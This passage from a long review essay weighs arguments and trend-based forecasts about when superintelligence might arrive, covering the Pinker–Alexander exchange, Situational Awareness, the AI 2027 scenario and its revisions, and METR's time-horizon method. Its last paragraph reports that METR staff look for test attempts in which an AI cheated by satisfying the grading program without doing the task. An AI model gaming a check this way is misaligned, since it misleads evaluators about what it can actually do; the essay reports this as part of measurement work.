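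Premise 2 is true, but it concerns knowledge that AI developers rarely have about any of their systems. Nobody writes out the operations by which a language model translates a sentence. Developers choose a design, a body of data and a training procedure, and the training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does the task well. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its developers could not have listed in advance the steps that led to the solution. Hattiangadi could instead use a weaker premise that is harder to answer, namely that nobody knows which design and training procedure would produce a machine smarter than people.

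Premise 3 is wrong as it stands, because people can know how to build something and lack the money, materials or time. A British government committee concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, four years before anyone had one. If AI needed only more chips and data to become superintelligent, developers would already know how to build a superintelligence but be unable to do it yet. But in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough.

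### Häggström's reply

Häggström concentrates on premise 4. He points out that the only fact about AI the argument uses is that the technology doesn't exist yet. If the argument worked, it would work equally against concern about any other technology that nobody has built. It would also leave economists with no rational basis for forecasting growth, which comes mainly from new and improved technology.

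Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about what nuclear weapons might mean. Häggström argues that, since nobody had yet built the technology, Hattiangadi's standard implies that Rutherford was fully justified and the letter had no rational basis, which he calls "a crazy position to take".

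This counterexample defeats premise 4 as a general rule, but it is weak evidence of how often such speculation comes true. People remember Rutherford's remark because he was wrong, and they have mostly forgotten the scientists who rightly dismissed inventions that never arrived. The letter also rested on stronger evidence than the 1933 idea, since chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. A physicist who gave the bomb a low probability in 1933 and a much higher one in 1939 would have reasoned well both times.

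The example of economic growth supports a more general forecast, that AI will be better in 2030 than in 2026. An economist can expect output to rise by 2% a year without naming any future invention, because many inventions contribute and they have kept coming for a long time. The forecast that AI will be smarter than people by 2030 is more specific, and it requires an estimate of how much AI would still have to improve.

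### How much a missing method should count

Someone can reject premise 4 and still think that lacking a method makes superintelligence by 2030 less likely. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a reader gives it a 20% chance, without yet having considered whether anyone knows how to build it. If superintelligence is not coming by 2030, the method will almost certainly be unknown in 2026. If it is coming by then, the method might be known or might still be missing, and how much the reader should move depends on the chance that it is still missing:

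| Chance that the method is still unknown in 2026 if superintelligence arrives by 2030 | New credence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 4% | 1% |

To bring this reader down to 1%, Hattiangadi would have to show that people almost always know how to build a technology four years before they build it. The atomic bomb fits that pattern, so Häggström's own example helps her more on a four-year horizon than on a twelve-year one. Machine learning fits it badly, because developers often find out what a training method can do only by running it. They could be using the right method for building a superintelligence before anyone knew it was the right one.

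The reader would also need to have reached 20% without considering that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence. Few forecasts leave this out. Nearly everyone who gives a date knows it and has presumably allowed for it, so lowering their estimates again for the same reason would count it twice.

Newport makes a stronger claim than Hattiangadi, that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all. This would justify a low credence, but he can't infer it from having no idea how to build a superintelligence, because someone who doesn't know what steps are needed usually doesn't know how many there are. One can know that a particular method will fail without knowing what would succeed, as doctors know that aspirin doesn't cure cancer. But doctors know this from trials, and Newport would likewise need evidence of what larger models and AI-assisted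 research fail to achieve. He dismisses the hope that AI systems will work out the missing steps themselves as a trope that futurists have been promoting since the 1960s. The idea's age is a fair reason for suspicion, but no AI could do such research in the 1960s, and whether one can now has to be measured.

### No known obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares acknowledge a similar ignorance but urge concern. They describe how hard companies are trying to build superintelligence in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, hired its chief executive to run a new superintelligence laboratory, and offered as much as $200 million to a single researcher. They grant that this doesn't put smarter-than-human AI "just around the corner" and leave open whether serious obstacles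 remain. But after decades of thinking about the subject, they see no "principled barrier" to building it.

The lack of any known barrier in principle supports the view that superintelligence is possible, and that nobody can rule it out for the next few years. It doesn't help much in predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because the same was true in earlier decades. Nobody knew of such a barrier in 1965, when Good published his argument and expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1650, 1800 and 1950, mathematicians knew of no reason why Fermat's Last Theorem should be unprovable, but the proof came only in 1994.

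Failing to find an obstacle is some evidence that none exists, provided that people have looked in the right places. Suppose someone thinks a fundamental barrier is as likely to exist as not, and that researchers would have had a 30% chance of finding it by now if it existed. Their failure to find one raises the probability that there is no barrier from 50% to 59%. Even certainty that there is no barrier wouldn't show that superintelligence will arrive soon, because the ordinary work of building it could still take a century.

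Meta's spending is more informative because it is new. More researchers with more computers will reach any given result sooner, so the spending should move forecasts towards earlier dates. But investors can be wrong about how close a goal is. Companies spent billions of dollars on driverless cars in the 2010s and missed many of the launch dates they announced. To estimate a date from spending, we would need to know how much progress each dollar buys and how much more progress is needed.

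Yudkowsky and Soares can urge concern without any of this, because people reasonably insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. This also makes Hattiangadi's conclusion harder to defend. To show that there is "no rational basis for concern", she needs a probability close to zero or some reason to ignore a higher one. Williams points out that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take imminent superintelligence seriously. Their opinion is modest evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the idea has no basis at all.

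### Pinker's objection to a scale of intelligence

Pinker had been sceptical of AI doomsday scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport, and offered his arguments in writing instead.

Alexander's reply of 6 October quotes Pinker's argument about intelligence. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. He adds that such a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which limits what it can know.

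Alexander answers that he needs only a common-sense comparison. GPT-6, a recent model in OpenAI's GPT series, is more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He concludes that the series will pass human intelligence at some point.

Alexander also argues that Pinker's view has a poor record. In 2022 the two men took part in a long exchange, partly by email, about whether later GPT models would eventually do all the intellectual work that humans do. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the exchange. Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander says that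 he predicted larger models would get past such failures, that Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and that GPT-4 then answered the question easily. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that the models of the day couldn't infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

The two men made opposite predictions about the trophies, and Alexander was right. Such cases show that a model's particular failures are a poor guide to what later models will be unable to do, but not how far the improvement will go. A model can learn to add trophies and still be far from able to run a research programme.

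### Where the ceiling might be

Like Good's series of machines, the GPT series could keep improving and still stop short of superintelligence. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually flatten, but says we have no compelling argument for placing the ceiling "just before the AI reaches human level" or anywhere else. This is again an argument from ignorance of obstacles, and its strength depends on the range of possible ceilings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ability ran from 0 to 100, with AI now at 60, the best people at 70 and superintelligence at 90. If the ceiling were equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, there would be a 25% chance that AI never passed the best people and a 75% chance that it never became superintelligent. If the scale ran to 1,000 instead, those chances would be about 1% and 3%.

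Not knowing where the ceiling is is therefore compatible with almost any probability of superintelligence, depending on how much room one imagines above human level. Alexander is right that Pinker has no evidence for a ceiling at human level. If AI is already close to human level and still improving, Alexander's argument makes it reasonable to expect that AI will eventually pass people. But the argument doesn't show when that would happen, or that AI would go on to greatly exceed people, as superintelligence requires.

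### Whether abilities rise together

Alexander draws on psychology to argue that general intelligence is more than a figure of speech. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*. Alexander notes that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and in comparisons across species that include birds. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without specific training in those skills.

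This evidence shows that abilities are correlated, but not that they have a single cause. Newer cars are faster, safer and more reliable than the cars of 1950 because engineers improved many parts, not because cars have a single general quality that increased. AI developers have likewise given each generation of systems more computing power, more data and better training, any of which could raise many abilities together. A correlation among existing minds also can't show how much further any of them could go.

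However, the common cause may be enough for a forecast. A superintelligence could consist of a hundred separate mechanisms, and if more computing power and better training keep improving all of them, the forecast does not depend on whether we call the result one quantity. To defeat the forecast, Pinker would have to identify important abilities that will not improve with the rest.

Pinker (2026) published a much longer rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. He kept to his view of intelligence, which Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, sums up as "a mechanism, not an elixir". On this view, intelligence has parts suited to particular jobs, so enlarging it might not help with other jobs, whereas a larger dose of an elixir would help with any problem. Robbins, who judges the exchange in the manner of the novelist Ayn Rand, sides with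 Pinker on this point and asks what the machine is supposed to be smarter *at*.

Pinker is right that there is no elixir, but a mechanism can be very general. A computer is a mechanism that can run any program that fits in its memory. The human brain is also a mechanism, and people use it for calculus and chess, which played no part in its evolution. We find out how widely a mechanism's abilities extend by testing it. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer to Robbins's question is virtually everything.

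### Amounts of intelligence

Mike Brock (2026) takes Pinker's complaint about quantity further in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He recalls that in 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence, for measurement purposes, as whatever intelligence tests test. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about seventy expert definitions, no two of which quite agreed. Brock doesn't offer his own definition, but argues that whatever intelligence is, nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in amounts. He says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes that assumption especially plainly.

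The complaint weakens some arguments more than others. If one model does better than another at every task, we can call it more intelligent without any unit of measurement. Alexander's comparison of GPT-6 with GPT-3 is close to this. If one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, which is more intelligent depends on how much each task matters, and somebody has to decide that. There may therefore never be a definite day on which AI passes human intelligence. Chalmers's proportionality thesis needs a scale on which 10% is a definite amount, because otherwise calling a machine "10% more intelligent" than its predecessor means nothing. That is a good reason for him to fall back on a measurable ability such as programming.

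The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects a single scale in his interview with Alex Arnold, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026). Arnold summarizes Crane's wider case as the view that having a mind requires being an organism with one point of view, and that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once has no such point of view. Crane may be right about minds, but Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and a system with no point of view could still outperform people at any task we can score.

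In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Richard Hanania published an earlier email discussion with Pinker that began from a different doubt. Hanania had written about diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that beyond some level, being cleverer helps less and less. This could be true even if intelligence were a well-defined quantity. Diminishing returns would limit what a superintelligence could accomplish, and if they also applied to AI research, they would slow progress towards building one.

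### Knowledge that thinking can't supply

The last part of Pinker's argument, that some facts can't be worked out by reasoning alone, doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. A drug may fail for reasons that nobody could have deduced from existing data and that only a trial will reveal. GPT-4's success with the trophies is irrelevant to this point, because the question contained everything needed to answer it. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, because a proof requires no new observations.

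But people have to learn from observation too. To surpass them, an AI would only have to learn more from the same data, choose better experiments or run more of them. None of this requires the omniscience that Pinker attributes to the superintelligence in doomsday scenarios. Slow experiments would delay even a very capable AI, but they limit the speed of progress more than the level it can reach. Pinker's objection is therefore serious against superintelligence by 2030 but weaker against superintelligence by 2045.

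## Two trend-based forecasts, Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Two widely read forecasts extend measured trends to estimate when superintelligence could arrive, a question that Good's argument and the objections of principle leave open. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario told almost month by month. Both put human-level AI at around 2027 and superintelligence soon after.

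### Adding up orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that the people building AI correctly predicted the advances of recent years because they "trusted the trendlines." His own forecast extends the same trendlines. He counts orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If developers use ten times as much computing power, and their algorithms need only a tenth as much for the same result, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude.

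An abstract for a talk he gave that autumn, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), has the yearly rates: about half an order of magnitude from computing power and about half from algorithms. Over four years they add up to four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, puts a range around this and compares it with the four years that led from GPT-2 to GPT-4:

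| Orders of magnitude gained | 2019 to 2023 | 2023 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute, total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

He also adds "unhobbling" to the sum, but doesn't put a number on it. This is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Early chatbots had to answer at once, from memory. Developers could turn them into agents that carry out whole jobs by giving them tools, long-term memory and time to think.

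He then uses effective compute to forecast ability. He says GPT-2 was roughly as able as a preschool child, and GPT-4 as able as a smart high-school student. If effective compute grows by a similar amount over the next four years, he argues, ability should make a similar jump, from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert who can do AI research.

This is the step Aschenbrenner assumes. Developers can measure computing power and estimate algorithmic efficiency, but nobody has measured ability in years of schooling. The comparison also leaves out how uneven GPT-4's abilities were. It knew far more law and medicine than any high-school student, yet it couldn't have run a school newspaper for a term. Much of what it lacked compared with a working researcher was the ability to pursue a long task and notice its own mistakes, which had barely improved since GPT-2. Aschenbrenner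 relies on unhobbling to supply that ability, so his forecast depends most heavily on its least measured part. Even the measured part might fall short, since three orders of magnitude would be only half to two-thirds of the earlier gain.

Situational Awareness adds numbers to Good's argument to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks companies could run the equivalent of many millions of automated AI researchers, which could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is five orders of magnitude, which would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from an expert-level AI. He recognizes that experiments need scarce computing power, but argues that automated researchers would use it much more efficiently than people do. The tenfold speed-up depends on how much more efficiently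 they would use it, and he had no measurement of that.

### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI agents gradually take over its research. The company races on in one ending and slows down in the other, but AI becomes superintelligent in both. Several supplements explain the reasoning behind the story.

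The path begins with a superhuman coder, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define strictly in *Timelines Forecast*. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman coder must be able to carry out experiments but need not be good at choosing them. That skill, which AI researchers call research taste, comes with the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

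A supplement on takeoff, the period between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, gives each milestone a multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with the AI's help than with human researchers alone. It also estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI or extra computing power.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Years people alone would need from the previous milestone |
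|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | about 4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 19 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | 95 |

Between August and November, for example, the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 and is typically about 80. At 80 times the normal speed, 19 years of human research takes about three months. Speedups like this fit well over a century of human research into nine months.

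The arithmetic is sound, but both the multipliers and the years of human work are guesses. Nobody has observed an AI with a multiplier of 80, and nobody knows how many years of human work separate a very good AI researcher from one far better than any person. Even for a superhuman coder, Eli Lifland, who did much of the forecasting, gave the multiplier an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he said only that a fast takeoff was "very plausible" on the team's estimates, and he acknowledged that further software research brings diminishing returns. He also expects a takeoff that starts early to be faster, because if AI needs little further progress to automate coding, it probably needs little more to reach superintelligence.

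### Two ways of dating the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when the first milestone would be reached. One method extends a trend published by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on an extended version of METR's tests, though his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

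Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes a little over 16 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, they take about 73 months in total and end in spring 2031. Lifland gave this exponential growth a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 37 months in total and end in spring 2028. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. The full model then adjusts for cost and speed, unreleased models, and AI's help with AI research along the way.

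The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic tasks in AI research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a levelling-off curve to the best scores and expected AI to reach the level of the best human in 2026. They then listed abilities such an AI might still lack, such as handling a very large body of code, working from a vague description without tests to check its results, or running several connected projects at once. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress, added up the months, and shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research.

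Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch also took part, and they were much less optimistic about the gaps. Lifland expected AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback in 6 months, while FutureSearch expected 18. The median dates for a superhuman coder were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
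| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The three overall judgements allow for things the models leave out, such as politics and the economy. All are later than the scenario's date of March 2027, FutureSearch's by about six years. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, suggested in the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that the scenario be read as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

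### The curve that reaches infinity

A blogger who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique of the model in June 2025, concentrating on its superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028, whatever the starting horizon.

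If the best AI of March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, a 900-fold difference, it would have needed almost four more years to reach tasks of ten working years under exponential growth, but only five more months on the superexponential curve. The forecast date therefore hardly depends on how good AI is today. It depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. Titotal complained that this assumption had little support, and that the model's curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly when he ran it backwards.

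Lifland replied that someone who starts the model at a horizon of one second should also make superexponential growth less likely at first, because he thinks the reasons to expect such growth are stronger at long horizons. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, and he built it into the May 2025 revision, in which the chance of superexponential growth rises as horizons lengthen. But his answer doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is.

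By the time of the AXRP interview, he had raised his probability of superexponential growth from 45% to 90%, though he now measures that growth against effective compute instead of calendar time. He argues that AI will eventually be better than the best people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks that an AI able to do a hundred-year task would need few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks takes many.

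The interviewer, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, asked why 2027 was a reasonable year for the curve to reach infinity, rather than 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set the curve partly by estimating how much harder various jumps in task length would be, before he knew what dates his estimates implied. He also looked at past data, to which he gives only some weight. His argument makes a good case that horizons will grow faster than exponentially at some point, but a sceptic can accept all of it and still expect that point to come in the 2040s.

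### Mistakes and revisions

Titotal also noticed that a graph the AI Futures Project had used to publicize the forecast didn't show a typical run of its model. The team agreed and apologized. It also dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth and accepted that its RE-Bench forecast didn't fit well with its time-horizon forecast. The team admitted that the levelling-off curve for RE-Bench depends on a guess about the highest possible score, but maintained that fitting a curve with a guess was better than not fitting one at all.

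Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. His median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizons model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The largest single change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which is Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. It added 13 months to the first model's median and 8 months to the second's.

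In December 2025 the team also disclosed a programming error. The model was meant to raise the speed-up from AI gradually as AI approached the superhuman coder milestone. In the team's example, AI speeds up research 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end. Halfway there, the model should have used a speed-up of 1.87 but used 3.06. The error made the median forecast about nine months earlier.

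These corrections show that changing one reasonable assumption or fixing one mistake can easily move the median by a year or more. None of them made a superhuman coder in 2027 impossible, or even very unlikely. Outsiders could find these faults because the team published its code, and few other forecasts of superintelligence can be checked this way.

*Comments on AI 2027* makes the more general objection that people are bad at listing what a job requires, so once AI closes the gaps they thought of, they discover more. For example, researchers once thought that an AI able to play chess well would need most of human intelligence. One of the forecasters answered that when AI solved earlier benchmarks, it was more obviously still far from automating coding, but agreed that the history was a reason for caution. The forecast adds time for unforeseen gaps, 5.5 months in Lifland's version and almost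 15 in FutureSearch's, but how much to add is a matter of opinion.

### Story and argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus charged that *AI 2027* relies on narrative where it should give an argument. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, although every added detail makes the whole less probable. If a story has ten independent parts, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%. A reviewer for Inference Magazine similarly called the scenario "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen".

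Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to get the overall course right and then had to fill in details that each seemed improbable, such as exactly which goals the AIs would have. He thinks a concrete story is useful because other people can say where they think it goes wrong. He also said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument, which is close to Marcus's complaint.

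The way the team wrote *AI 2027* supports part of the charge. The text was almost finished before METR published the trend that the timelines model extends. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began in early 2024. By publication, his median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028, but the team kept the earlier date, partly because, as Alexander wrote, "it would be annoying to change". According to Lifland, the timelines and takeoff supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning and influenced the story only slightly.

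Kokotajlo's original reasons were simpler than the model. AI in 2024 already seemed good at almost everything except long tasks, developers had only begun to train it on those, and he expected it to master every benchmark he knew of by about 2027. This is an informed judgement, and weaknesses in the model built afterwards don't refute it. But readers who were persuaded because the date seemed to come from a calculation have less reason for confidence than they thought.

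The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a replacement for the original models, defends this use of judgement. It argues that any good forecaster has to weigh arguments that no formula captures, and that a quantitative model helps to combine them consistently. This is a sensible reply to anyone who wants forecasts without intuition. But it also means that the forecast can persuade outsiders only as far as they trust the forecasters, so the forecasters' record matters.

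### What had happened by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's growth rates have held up. Genewein and colleagues estimate growth of 0.57 orders of magnitude a year for computing power and 0.48 for algorithms, close to his 0.5 for each. Agents did follow chatbots, as he expected. He called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and a year remains for that to happen. It is still unclear whether the assumed step holds, because AI has surpassed experts at some tasks but not at others.

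*AI 2027* made many more checkable predictions. In autumn 2025, an outside reviewer judged in *Checking in on AI-2027* that the world was about a month behind the scenario. The forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) were harsher in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finding that progress on their numerical predictions had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. They considered most of their descriptive predictions on schedule.

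The results varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion by October 2025, four months late.
- Coding agents spread through software companies, while agents that shop and manage budgets struggled to find users, much as the scenario described.
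- AI's contribution to the speed of AI research had reached only 17% of the level they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated it at the start.

The last item matters most because the path to superintelligence depends on AI speeding up AI research. The forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores could have been exactly right even if no intelligence explosion were coming.

The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that the team had publicized. It was therefore fair for the team to say that progress was on time, and for readers who remembered the graph to say that it was far behind.

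All of this concerns the part of the scenario in which AI improves at a fairly ordinary rate. The scenario doesn't reach a superhuman coder until March 2027 or superintelligence until that December. Good forecasting results for 2025 and 2026 are therefore some evidence that the team understands current AI, but weak evidence about what follows. Many people who expect no intelligence explosion could also have predicted better agents and higher revenue, though most would have predicted less of both. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had nearly all expected slower progress than occurred.

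In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the following five years. *AI 2027* says the scenario got many things wrong but foresaw models that reason step by step, the use of more computing power while a model answers, American export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. Even *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, calls the earlier scenario "famously prescient". The scenario was most clearly wrong about AI propaganda, which has been less effective than Kokotajlo feared.

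Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario deserves the praise, though it would have received less attention if it had failed, and most forecasters' best guesses from 2021 are never singled out. The praise is also for a different kind of prediction from the one in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo has said feels more speculative to him than the 2021 scenario did when he wrote it. The 2021 scenario extended ordinary trends, while *AI 2027* does so for about two years and then tries to describe an intelligence explosion.

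### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project now updates its dates every few months. It has replaced the superhuman coder with an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for this milestone forward by more than a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or how sharply the curve will bend. They added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Their dates hardly changed in that update, but they changed a great deal three months later:

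| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Human-level AI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so his expectations changed even more during 2026 than the dates suggest.

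In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would be close to superintelligence but somewhat short of it, because Bostrom's definition requires AI to greatly exceed people.

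Their main reason was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI probably caused most of the change. Lifland and his co-authors inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. When they reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in their model, AI did not speed up progress this much until about April 2027, so on this measure the world was five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

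If METR is right, the August model was badly wrong, but in the opposite direction from what its critics claimed. The team offers several possible explanations and could not decide between them. A model that has failed in this way needs wider uncertainty in both directions, not just earlier dates.

Several methods support the new dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028, and doing the same with the share of research tasks that the company has automated gives late 2027. The team's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. Most of these methods use data from the same company over the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

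The team published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, but thought them very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It also pointed out that outsiders can see more of the evidence for some figures than for others. A published curve supports the estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Much less public evidence supports the claim that AI caused about 80% of the increase, or the 1.7-fold figure that depends on this share, because Anthropic had METR remove material from the public report. METR presented the 80% as a guess. The forecast for 2027 depends more on the 1.7-fold figure than on the 1.9-fold one.

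Other people who take METR's findings seriously are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's report but now doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up.

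His more important objection would stand even if it had, because METR studied whether AI is automating AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence late, or never, accept that this could happen soon. They doubt that an AI which excels at AI research would quickly become better than experts at everything else, because it would need data from fields where experience is slow and expensive to collect. In the team's model, that step is just more AI research, as it was in the 2025 scenario, which assigned 19 and 95 years of human work to its last two steps. Nothing measured at Anthropic bears on whether this is right, so the measurements gave people who doubted it in October no reason to believe it in November.

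## The length of tasks AI can complete, in tests and at work

The *AI 2027* team based one of its forecasting methods on METR's time horizons, and many others who expect human-level AI soon cite the same data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the influence of these horizons, quotes the AI Futures Project as calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's horizons with new data on AI's daily work at OpenAI and Google, and concluded that AI's horizons there were dozens of times shorter.

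### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to express AI's abilities in human working time, a unit people understand. METR has since changed many of the tasks but still follows the same steps.

METR first times people on its tasks. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a program to sort items into categories. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and typically gets about four attempts at each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29%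 of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then has an AI attempt each of the same tasks six times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and staff also look for attempts in which the AI cheated by satisfying the program without doing the task.

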